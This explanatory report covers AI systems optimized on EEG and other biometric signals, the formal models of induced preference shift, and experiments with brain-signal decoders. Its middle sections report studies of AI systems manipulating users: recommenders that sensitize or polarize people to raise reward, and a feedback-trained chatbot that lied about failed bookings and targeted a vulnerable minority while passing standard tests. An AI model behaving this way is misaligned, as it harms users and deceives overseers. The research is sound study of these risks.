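# Optimizing AI systems on neural and biometric signals, and the neurorights laws that respond

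## Brain and body signals, and how an AI system can be optimized on them

A recommender is software that picks the next video, song or article for a user. Most recommenders learn from behavior such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Developers can also tune recommenders and other AI systems on measurements of the user's brain and body, such as brain waves, heart rate, pupil size or facial expression. Researchers have experimented with this for more than a decade, and sensors that once required a laboratory are now built into headphones. Chile, several US states and the European Union have adopted rules relevant to this practice, some of them in the name of neurorights, which protect the brain and mind from unwanted access or alteration.

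A short-video app could choose clips using signals from earbuds that record EEG (electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the head). The app plays a clip, the earbuds send their signal to the phone, and a program estimates how absorbed the user is. The app uses that estimate to pick the next clip, then measures again. This cycle of measuring a person, changing what they see and measuring again is called a closed loop.

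The app is hypothetical, but its parts exist. NextSense sells EEG earbuds, and Pero reports in *Neurable's Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout* (2026) that Neurable's latest headphones take readings whenever the wearer has them on. In *EEG-SVRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used EEG caps to record 30 students as they swiped through videos on a popular platform, covering 3,657 viewings.

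### What the sensors pick up

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. EEG and brain scans measure activity in the central nervous system. Signals from the muscles, heart, skin, pupils and face reflect activity in peripheral nerves.

EEG registers the summed voltage of large populations of neurons, millisecond by millisecond. Analysts usually sort the signal into frequency bands. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, associate alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) with relaxed wakefulness and beta waves (12 to 30) with alertness. The signal is noisy, and recording from the ear works less well than recording from the scalp. Geirnaert, Kappel and Kidmose (2025), in *A Direct Comparison of Simultaneously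 Recorded Scalp, Around-Ear, and In-Ear EEG*, played two competing talks to 15 people, told them which one to follow, and used the EEG to identify the talker each person was attending to. With 60 seconds of signal, they were right 83.4% of the time using scalp electrodes, 67.2% using electrodes around the ear and 61.1% using electrodes inside it. Guessing would give 50%. Many short videos last no more than a minute, so an app using ear electrodes this way would have only weak evidence of a viewer's attention by the end of one. The researchers see more promise in tracking attention over longer periods.

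An earpiece also picks up signals from outside the brain. *Earable Platform with Integrated Simultaneous EEG Sensing and Auditory Stimulation* (Lee, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records EEG while it plays audio. It detected eye blinks and jaw clenches along with brain rhythms.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygenation. It can locate that activity to within millimetres, as Moshfeghi and Mcguire (2025) explain in *Brain-Machine Interfaces & Information Retrieval Challenges and Opportunities*, but it needs a large stationary scanner. The blood response is also slow, peaking about 5 to 6 seconds after a brief stimulus, a figure that Idesis and colleagues give for a light-based method that tracks the same response. Since people won't be in a scanner when they browse videos at home, a video app would use fMRI as a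 source of data for models that later run without it.

Surface electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. The signal is nearly immediate and can reflect attempted movements as well as completed ones. *MyoGestic*, a 2025 paper, describes a 32-electrode bracelet that decodes attempted hand movements, including those of people who have lost the use of the hand. Moving wires and slipping electrodes add noise, which is largely why earlier systems needed more than ten sensors to track the fingers and wrist, according to *All-printed nanomembrane wireless bioelectronics using a biocompatible solderable graphene*.

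Heart rate and skin conductance reflect activity in the autonomic nervous system, the part of the peripheral nervous system that works without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch speeds up the heart and makes the palms sweat, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart. An optical sensor on the wrist or ear can detect each pulse beat, but some common measures of heart rate variability use about five minutes of recording. Skin conductance has a slowly drifting baseline with faster responses on top, which follow a stimulus within roughly 1 to 5 seconds, according to *Mutual Information between EDA and EEG in Multiple Cognitive Tasks*. Skin conductance shows how aroused a person is but gives little indication of which emotion is the cause. Exercise and breathing also affect both signals.

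Pupils widen with mental effort and excitement, but they respond far more to light. In *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance*, Pan, Klímová and colleagues (2022) gave people easy and hard spoken arithmetic problems while the screen stepped through ten brightness levels. Harder problems widened the pupils, mostly at low and medium brightness, and the pattern differed from person to person. Average heart rate did not differ significantly (68.1 beats per minute on hard problems, 66.6 on easy ones). A pupil takes 0.2 to 1.5 seconds to shrink fully when the screen brightens, and 10 to 30 seconds to open fully when it darkens. Video changes brightness at every cut, so an app would have to subtract the effect of its own pictures before it could use pupil size to measure a viewer's effort or excitement.

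Recording facial expression takes only a camera, and expressions change within a fraction of a second, but they are the signal a person can most easily fake. *GLSTNet*, a 2026 paper on recognizing emotion from EEG, lists habit, deliberate masking, recording conditions and culture among the things that distort facial expression signals.

Central and peripheral signals are therefore easier to separate in anatomy than in data. Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, argues that heart rate, breathing or pupil size can reveal the same state as a brain recording, and doubts that anyone can fully separate data from the two systems. The jaw clench picked up by the EEG earpiece is a small example of this difficulty. Statutes still distinguish between the two, but they draw the line in different places.

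### From a signal to an estimate

Researchers usually describe affect, a person's feeling state, with two numbers. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. A horror scene and a last-minute goal may both produce high arousal but differ widely in valence. Skin conductance reflects arousal, so an app cannot use it alone to determine whether its user is enjoying the experience.

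A decoder is a model that turns a measured signal into an estimate of an inner state, that is, of what a person feels, attends to, wants or believes at the time. The one in the two-talker experiment is simple enough to write out. Let *X* be the EEG from every electrode at delays of 0 to 400 milliseconds, and let *s* be some feature of the attended speech, such as its loudness over time. Training finds the weights *d* that minimize

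‖*s* − *Xd*‖² + λ‖*d*‖²

The first term makes the reconstruction *Xd* resemble the speech the person was following. The second keeps the weights small to keep the model from fitting noise. Given new EEG, the program reconstructs the speech, compares it with each talker's speech, and picks the talker whose speech correlates better.

An encoding model does the reverse of a decoder, predicting the brain's response to an image, sound, text or video. Once trained, it can score a thousand clips before anyone has watched them, whereas a decoder needs a person wearing a sensor.

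### Objectives and proxies

Every recommender has an objective, also called its reward, which is the quantity its builders designed or trained it to increase. A video app might use viewing time, which is a rough proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the designer or user cares about. Moshfeghi and Mcguire point out that a click or a long look may reflect interest, confusion, or bias in how people interact with the page. Among the students in the video experiment, pressing "like" correlated at 0.56 with how well the clip matched their interests, which accounts for less than a third of the variation, and at 0.51 with how pleasant they found it.

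The main argument for using brain and body signals is that they might come closer to the experience itself, but they are still proxies. An app can only maximize a decoder's estimate of enjoyment, which differs from the person's actual enjoyment whenever the decoder is wrong.

### Three ways into the system

An AI system can use a signal as context for its next choice. For example, an app can detect that its user seems tired and use this as it would use the time of day, without changing its objective. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by adding 310 EEG features to five standard recommendation models whose only input had been which user watched which video. The models predicted seven outcomes, including likes, immersion and valence. By a count of their published scores, EEG improved 29 of the 35 results, 11 of them significantly. The gains were modest, with the largest raising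 one model's score for valence from 0.586 to 0.625, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The EEG came from the same viewing whose rating the model had to predict, so the test shows that brain signals carry information about how a viewer responded to a clip, but not how much they help in choosing the next one.

When an AI system uses brain or body signals as context, the risk depends mostly on the system's objective. If tired people watch longer, an app built to maximize viewing time does better by detecting when its user is tired and acting on it. The app stops receiving the signals when the user takes off the earbuds that record them.

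A signal can also serve as the reward, so that the system learns to do whatever raises the reading. The clearest examples come from robotics, where researchers use error-related potentials, which are brain responses that arise when a person sees something go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) recommends them as a "reward proxy" because people produce them involuntarily and without interrupting the task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a seven-jointed robot arm learned to reach around obstacles faster when its reward included these signals. Its success rate was higher than that of an arm trained without them only at some weightings of the brain data in the reward.

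Human reactions help train a robot arm to move well, but in a video app with the same design, the reaction itself would be the goal. Any clip that raised decoded excitement would count as a success, even if the user would not have chosen to be excited, or if the clip only made people clench their jaws and the decoder misread that as excitement.

Finally, developers can train a model on these signals and later use it on people who wear no sensor. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from people in a driving simulator while the car ahead braked without warning, and kept the data from 20 of them. The braking evoked an EEG peak 300 to 500 milliseconds later, which was stronger when the driver had to react. The team then trained a small network to predict from the road images alone whether a moment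 would evoke a strong response. It was right 82% of the time, on data split about evenly between strong and weak responses.

That prediction went into the reward of a simulated self-driving car:

reward = β × (predicted brain response) + terms for collisions, idling and following distance

with β set to −1, so that the car lost points for situations that would tax a human driver. In the braking scenario it reached an average driving score of 79 out of 100, against 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) and 66 for a version trained on people's explicit comparisons of driving clips. With five training runs per method and a spread of more than 30 points around both the 79 and the 66, the lead over explicit comparisons is not secure. The predictor also works only for the scenario that produced its data.

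If the team had set β to +1, the same term would have rewarded the car for creating such moments. The brain data doesn't determine whether a system should reward or penalize predicted arousal, and a video company could just as well choose to reward it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar step for video, using a small EEG dataset to improve recommendations for a much larger group of users. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, directly on human brain data. Consent is difficult here because, although the volunteers in the simulator agreed to be recorded, a finished model may affect people who have never worn a sensor and so have no recording to withhold or delete and no device to take off.

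### Reading, adapting and changing

Reading a state means estimating it, as a headphone does when it reports its wearer's focus. Adapting to a state means using the estimate for some other goal. *EEGLog* (2022), an app for consumer EEG headsets, detected a listener's emotion and recommended music. Changing a state means making the state itself the target. *BEAMERS* (2022) also chose music from EEG, but it set a target valence and arousal score in advance and checked whether the listener reached it. Some consumer products now aim to change a state too. Athletech News reports that the NextSense earbuds adjust their sound in real time to deepen sleep or relaxation.

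A system can change a person's state without manipulating them. Someone who buys earbuds to help them sleep, for example, has chosen the target state themselves. Cases where the company chooses the target, or nobody does, are harder to judge. Even an app that only adapts to its user can cause an induced preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants or feels that results from the system's own actions. Moshfeghi and Mcguire worry about this in search engines, where interventions based on brain signals could shape what people come to believe while they are still forming an opinion.

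Do the new laws limit how a company may optimize a system to change a person's inner state, or do they cover only the collection and sharing of data about that state?

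## What formal models predict when a system is rewarded for a person's inner state

Rules about what a system may optimize matter only if the system would otherwise change people in ways they do not want. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulated users to study when that would happen. Most of this work concerns clicks and likes, but the same models apply when the reward comes from a brain or body signal.

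### The user as part of the environment

The standard models treat an AI system and its user as a closed loop. At each step *t* the user has an inner state *z*ₜ that the system cannot observe directly. The system picks some content *a*ₜ, a sensor takes a reading, and a decoder converts the reading into a reward *r*ₜ. The content also changes the user:

*z*ₜ₊₁ ~ P(*z* | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The user's next state depends on their current state, what the system just showed them, and some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing content. The system is trained to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is the planning horizon.

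Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, include in the person's state anything that affects how they judge what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. By their definition, a policy influences a person if that state develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. Induced preference shift applies the same comparison to preferences alone. If *u*ₜ stands for what the user wants at step *t*, a policy π induces a shift, relative to a baseline policy π₀, when

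P(*u*ₜ | π) ≠ P(*u*ₜ | π₀)

The definition needs a baseline because people's tastes change anyway. The baseline could be doing nothing or showing random content, and the two can give different results.

Suppose an app is rewarded for a user's measured excitement and can show either calm or provoking content. Calm content always scores 1. Provoking content scores 0.8 the first time but sensitizes the user, so it scores 2 after that. The user would rate calm content 1 and provoking content 0.2 at every step.

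| What the app shows for ten steps | Total measured excitement | Total by the user's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Calm content | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Provoking content | 0.8 + 9 × 2 = 18.8 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |

A short-sighted system compares only immediate scores, so it shows calm content every time and earns 10. A system that plans all ten steps provokes the user, scoring slightly less on the first step but earning 18.8 in total, while the user's total is 2 instead of 10. Planning two steps ahead would be enough to make the system provoke, since 0.8 + 2 is more than 1 + 1. Short-sightedness also protects only users who are still unsensitized. If the app shows provoking content once to gather data, that content then scores 2 against 1 for calm content, and even the short-sighted system provokes from then on.

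### Planning ahead and short-sightedness

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward available in the second state exceeds the best average available in the first, every optimal policy moves the person to the second state once the horizon is long enough. In the example, those averages are 2 and 1.

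Shortening a system's planning horizon does not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it increases reward immediately. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, though a longer horizon may prevent this. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

It is also hard to make a system reliably short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not, and they tested which changes in training would reveal it. In one test, an agent played a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by half a point in the current round and lowered it by a full point in the next. The team trained agents on the current round's reward only, and with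 ordinary training the agents defected, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although they were still trained on the current round's reward only. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, learned to cooperate in three of five runs even without population-based training.

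In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced more accurate predictions and also moved users' interests faster and further. The extra movement appeared only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, so tests of weaker systems would not have revealed it. A company that builds several short-sighted recommenders and keeps whichever one holds users longest selects in a similar way. Krueger et al. tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

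In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call user tampering "learnable" if changing the user's opinions could raise the system's reward. A system "exploits" it if it learns different recommendations from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions. In their simulation, a recommender that planned ahead chose 30 times among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. Showing partisan users the opposing side's articles made them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of its choices working out their views, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and the second half collecting clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not tamper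 with centrists. A crude policy that chose at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards, so tampering gained the system little, even though training repeatedly produced it.

Both simulations used tiny recommenders and a handful of user types, so they are out of date as tests of technology. A more lasting weakness is that the researchers wrote the users' psychology themselves. In one, interest in a topic always grew after a user saw it, and in the other, opposing views always polarized partisans. The results show that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect if it exists, but it takes field experiments on real feeds to show whether real people respond this way, how strongly, and whether the change wears off. Real recommenders do at least learn from the behavior they provoke. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*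 (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how a temporary campaign can alter a feed after the campaign ends, because the recommender has learned from users' responses to it.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

Later experiments replaced the hand-written users with language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging drug use or theft when users wanted that encouragement.

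The team then set up its therapy conversations so that only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background and treated the rest normally. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Countermeasures only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

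These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need long-range planning to exploit people. Extending the planning horizon to as many as ten steps did not significantly increase the harm, though training was unstable at that length and a better method might give a different result. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also report misaligned behavior in language models that compete for simulated audiences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent users in general. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Such a minority plausibly exists, but nobody has measured its size.

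### When the measurement is wrong

A system can also fail users without changing them, because it maximizes an estimate. Suppose an app chooses among 100 clips. Their true value to the user follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder adds independent, bell-shaped noise that also has variance 1. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51. The decoder's scores are more spread out by a factor of √2, so the best score averages about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Value and noise contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of that score is real:

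E[value | score] = score / 2 ≈ 1.77

The user still gains, because a random clip is worth 0. With 10,000 clips, the best score averages about 5.45 and the clip is worth about 2.72, so the decoder's exaggeration and the user's benefit both grow. Noise of this kind makes a system less useful than it looks, but not harmful.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, usually because it contains errors that a system can exploit. Suppose one clip in every hundred makes people clench their jaws, and the decoder misreads this as 8 extra points of enjoyment. A system that picks the highest-scoring clip will then choose one of these almost every time. Their true value averages 0, the same as for all clips, so choosing by score does no better than choosing at random. A check on randomly chosen clips would barely reveal the problem, since the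 correlation between score and true value falls only from 0.71 to 0.62.

Meta saw a milder form of this with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimized directly for hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users sent them. Heart reactions also correlated with users returning in their second week.

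The team then used the prediction as part of the reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the prediction raised heart reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". When pushed too far, the training also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. Those scores came from automated models, so they don't establish that users were worse off. The experiment shows that a proxy can predict users' behavior very well before optimization and still reward empty stock phrases afterwards.

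### Measuring and limiting the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies estimate how a recommender will change its users before releasing it. The method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers what each user probably wants now, then simulates how those wants would develop under a different recommender.

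The researchers tested this on simulated users. A recommender that planned ahead earned more engagement than a short-sighted one (7.49 against 5.71), but its choices scored lower on users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). The researchers then added two terms to the reward, which measured how well the content suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed on random content. With these terms, the planner's engagement fell to 5.28 and its score on initial preferences rose to 6.21. When the researchers had to rely on the network's estimates, the original planner scored 1.28 instead of −0.08, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. They had chosen a setting in which a planner would manipulate users, and they note that real preferences are more complex.

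The same kind of term can fail when the reward is a bodily signal. In the ten-step example, provoking content would excite an unsensitized user almost as much as calm content does, for a total of 8 against 10. Adding these totals to the reward with equal weight gives 18.8 + 8 = 26.8 for provoking content and 10 + 10 = 20 for calm content, so the system still chooses provoking content. The term would need a weight above 4.4 to reverse the choice. If it used the user's own ratings instead, a weight above 1.1 would be enough, but a company that keeps only sensor readings would not have those ratings.

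In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of a person's state "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate, as with political beliefs. They train the system to evaluate its actions as if those actions had no effect on the delicate part. In the ten-step example, the system would plan as if the user could never become sensitized. The predicted reward would be 8 for provoking content and 10 for calm content, so the system would show calm content. But if something else had already sensitized the user, the system could take advantage of that.

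In a simulated recommender, removing the incentive to change users slowed the drift in their preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where unplanned side effects are mostly harmless.

The approach is also difficult to apply to body signals. A recommender can earn clicks by giving good service, without changing what its users believe. But if the whole reward is the user's excitement and the designer treats excitement as delicate, the system has no permitted way to earn reward. The designer would have to allow the system to cause momentary excitement but not a lasting change in excitability.

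Someone must also decide which version of the person should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much. A therapy chatbot that served only its user's initial preferences would keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user endorsed at the start. If every version of the person must do at least as well as without the system, the system's only option is often to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that caps both the total shift in preferences from a baseline and the shift in any single step. When preferences cannot be observed, it would compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. The budget would directly limit the effect on a person, but someone would still have to choose the baseline and the caps.

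### When influence counts as manipulation

Not every induced shift is manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ideas in existing definitions:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would raise the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning how its behavior will affect its objective. The authors stress that this implies nothing about a machine having a mind.
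- **Covertness:** the person does not know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

The planning app in the ten-step example probably meets all four, but each has problems in other cases. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Intent is hard to establish without knowing what the system predicts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a partial test: an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. When the reward is a reading of someone's excitement, such a path runs through the person's state by design, but the path alone does not prove intent.

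*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can work on a person who sees exactly what is happening, so defining manipulation as covert excludes some clear cases. People who know that their earbuds measure excitement may still not notice that an app is making them more excitable. Whether an influence is harmful depends on the baseline it is compared with and on whether bypassing someone's judgment counts as harm in itself, as it might when a form signs people up as organ donors by default.

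Researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and European law applies its own tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids part of the dispute by separately measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how far it changes what people believe and do, in experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. A system that adapts to body signals might need both measurements, since it could change someone considerably with clips that each look unremarkable.

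### What changes when the signal comes from the body

People can use clicks and ratings strategically. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups who rate items higher than they otherwise would to steer what the system promotes. Neither defense works well when the system measures pulse or brain waves. A viewer can fake a smile or take the sensor off, but while wearing it they cannot easily suppress a reaction or revise it after reflection.

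A written reaction also gives some sign of what it is about. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. A jump in heart rate gives no comparable sign of what caused it, and exercise can cause one as easily as delight or anger.

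Body signals are also far more plentiful. In the Meta study, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A sensor that reports once a second produces 600 readings in ten minutes. Neighboring readings overlap and many are noise, so they hold less information than 600 independent readings would, but a system can still learn much sooner what affects a particular person. That adds to the optimization pressure, the strength and persistence with which a system selects whatever raises its objective. The extra data could also help a system find the susceptible minority that the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study identified from written background, though none of these studies tested this.

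Finally, a sensor records only how the person reacts now. Unlike a questionnaire, a pulse reading can't show whether people are glad they spent the evening this way, or whether they like what the app has done to their taste. A bodily reward is therefore what Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a "real-time reward", which values each moment as the person experiences it at the time, even if the system has changed them. Their theorem about long horizons applies to this objective.

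Several of the same properties are also reasons to use body signals. Clicks are a rough proxy, and people rarely rate anything. An involuntary signal requires no effort from the user, avoids the temptation to give a flattering answer, and could reveal distress in someone who keeps watching. Combining it with clicks would also improve selection. If clicks and a decoder each equal true value plus independent noise of variance 1, the clip with the highest average of the two signals out of 100 has an expected true value of about 2.05, compared with 1.77 when using either signal alone. In the ten-step example, if the decoder tracked the user's own rating instead of excitement, even a planning system would show calm content, as long as provoking content did not also change that rating.

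Robotics offers some indirect support. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that the brain's error signals correlate with people's judgments of what a machine is doing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a simulated robot arm received task rewards plus a reward of 1 minus the decoded probability that a person had perceived an error. It performed about as well as an arm trained on a detailed, hand-designed reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, learning was faster with EEG from nearly all of the 12 people studied, including some whose decoders were only moderately accurate, so a noisy brain signal can be good enough to train on.

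These experiments did not compare brain signals with clicks, and an error signal is closer to a judgment than excitement is. In the robot-arm thesis, the researchers also trained the arm on recorded EEG, so the arm's actions could not affect the people who had supplied the recordings. A video app that used its viewers' signals as a reward would continually affect those viewers.

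## Experiments that read brain and body signals and adapt content to them

The formal models assume that a decoder's reading is related to what a person feels. Experiments with volunteers test how closely the two are related, and whether content improves when a system adapts it to the reading.

### How well decoders tell reactions apart

A decoder's accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it. They can train it on some of a person's recordings and test it on others from the same person. The task is harder when the recordings come from people the decoder has no data on, as they would when a new customer first puts on a headset.

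In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on reactions to shopping recommendations. In each trial, a participant read a search query, saw one to three products that matched it, and then saw a recommended product for four seconds. The recommendation was an exact match, a substitute, a complement or an irrelevant product. For the query "Avengers night light", the substitute was a Marvel night light and the complement was a light bulb. The team recorded 120 trials per person with 32 scalp electrodes and analyzed data from 19 people.

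Decoders trained separately for each person then had to tell two categories apart using one second of EEG. The best decoder for each pair of categories averaged 52.5% to 54.9% accuracy across participants, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also report averages of 57% to 60% after leaving out the people whose decoders performed near chance. Those higher figures deserve little weight, because some decoders that guessed at random would also score above 50%, and averaging only those would produce a similar rise.

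When the decoders were tested on people they had not been trained on, average accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 64.4%, depending on the pair. An accuracy well below 50% is as hard to explain as one well above it, so much of this spread may come from the small sample and the method. The decoders also used weighted averages of many trials, which reduces noise, whereas a recommender choosing the next item has only a single reaction to use.

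Asking people worked far better than using the EEG decoders, which could barely separate the same people's reactions. Participants put 71% of the products in the right category, and their median relevance rating was 5 out of 5 for exact matches and 1 for irrelevant items.

Other inner states may be easier to decode. Moshfeghi and Mcguire cite a study in which EEG models predicted with up to 90.1% accuracy when people realized they needed information. The evidence is weaker for short videos. In EEG-SVRec, the dataset of students swiping through clips, brain signals improved predictions only modestly.

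Studies of emotion often report higher accuracy. Dolgopolyi and Chatzipanagiotou (2025), in *EEG Emotion Recognition Through Deep Learning*, combined recordings of Chinese, French and German participants watching film clips chosen to evoke positive, neutral or negative emotions. Using only five electrodes, their network identified the correct category in 91% of 218 test trials. But they split the trials at random, so the same people appear in the training and test data. They defend this as similar to a product that recalibrates for each user. Many participants also watched the same clips, so the network may have partly learned to recognize the brain's response to particular clips rather than an emotion.

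The five electrodes match the positions on the EMOTIV Insight, a consumer headset, but the researchers took their data from laboratory recordings made with 62 electrodes. Their result therefore shows that a few well-placed electrodes can capture enough information in a laboratory. Consumer hardware can lose some of that information, as the weaker results from ear electrodes in the two-talker experiment suggest.

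For *MindMelody*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an emotion decoder on a public dataset of 32 people watching 40 music videos and tested it on people it had not learned from, which is the harder test. It was right 76.8% of the time for valence and 72.4% for arousal. Its estimates matched people's actual ratings only weakly, scoring 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal on a measure where 1 means exact agreement. The decoder could sort reactions coarsely but was poor at estimating their strength.

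Cameras need no electrodes and can measure a frown quite well, but researchers disagree about whether a frown means that the person is angry. One tradition in psychology holds that people everywhere express and recognize a small set of basic emotions in the same way. Dolgopolyi and Chatzipanagiotou review evidence that complicates this view. Cultures have "display rules" about which emotions people may show, and people in more collectivist societies more often suppress expressions that could disturb the group. A system trained on faces from one culture may therefore misread people from another. EEG partly shares this problem, because the brain patterns that accompany emotion also differ between cultures.

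### Frontal alpha asymmetry

Several of these studies rely on frontal alpha asymmetry, an index that needs only one electrode on each side of the forehead. Alpha waves tend to weaken where the cortex is more active. According to the hypothesis behind the index, a more active left side goes with positive feeling and the urge to approach something, and a more active right side goes with negative feeling and the urge to withdraw. The usual formula is

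asymmetry = log(alpha power on the right) − log(alpha power on the left)

so a higher value should mean a more positive state.

The index is cheap to measure but not very reliable. In *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification*, Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara (2026) report that agreement between repeated measurements of the same person is moderate within a session and only fair between sessions. Their review also cites meta-analyses that found very small effects when researchers used the index as a marker of depression or anxiety. The index works best when people have a strong reason to react, as with emotional films, social encounters or rewards.

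Researchers can also get the index's direction wrong. Koutroumpas and colleagues associate higher values with withdrawal in their methods section. In their results, they interpret the highest value, which occurred for exact product matches, as a sign of approach and positive feeling. The second reading fits the usual convention, but the average they report for exact matches is about 10⁻¹³. Under their formula, that would mean the two sides of the head differed by about one part in ten trillion. The index therefore gives little support to their claim that exact matches produced more positive feelings.

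### Using EEG to decide when an image is good enough

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete closed loop built around a decoder of satisfaction. The system was meant to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with the motor neuron disease ALS, steer an image generator.

They first trained the decoder on ten healthy volunteers, who each judged 130 images while wearing a 64-channel EEG cap. A volunteer read a prompt for five seconds, saw the image beside it for three, and pressed a button to rate the image satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The volunteer then rated it again, and the team discarded trials where the two ratings differed. The decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, and was right 80.7% of the time.

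The team checked that the decoder was not just detecting the hand getting ready to move. Accuracy peaked one to two seconds before the press and fell closer to it. Removing the electrodes at the front of the head reduced accuracy most, to 75.9%, while removing those over the brain's movement areas reduced it least. Two features of the design make accuracy look higher, at 80.7%, than it would be in everyday use. The team discarded inconsistent ratings, which removed the images people were unsure about, and those are probably the hardest to decode. The decoder also relies on a button press to mark which signals to analyze, but the people it is meant to help may be unable to press a button.

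The loop itself works as follows:

1. An image generator makes an image from the user's prompt.
2. The user looks at the image while the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied.
3. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system keeps the image and stops.
4. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the image with the original prompt, looks for defects and rewrites the prompt. The generator makes a new image, and the loop starts again, for up to five refinements.

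The EEG provides only a yes or a no, so the second model selects what to change without any information about what the user disliked.

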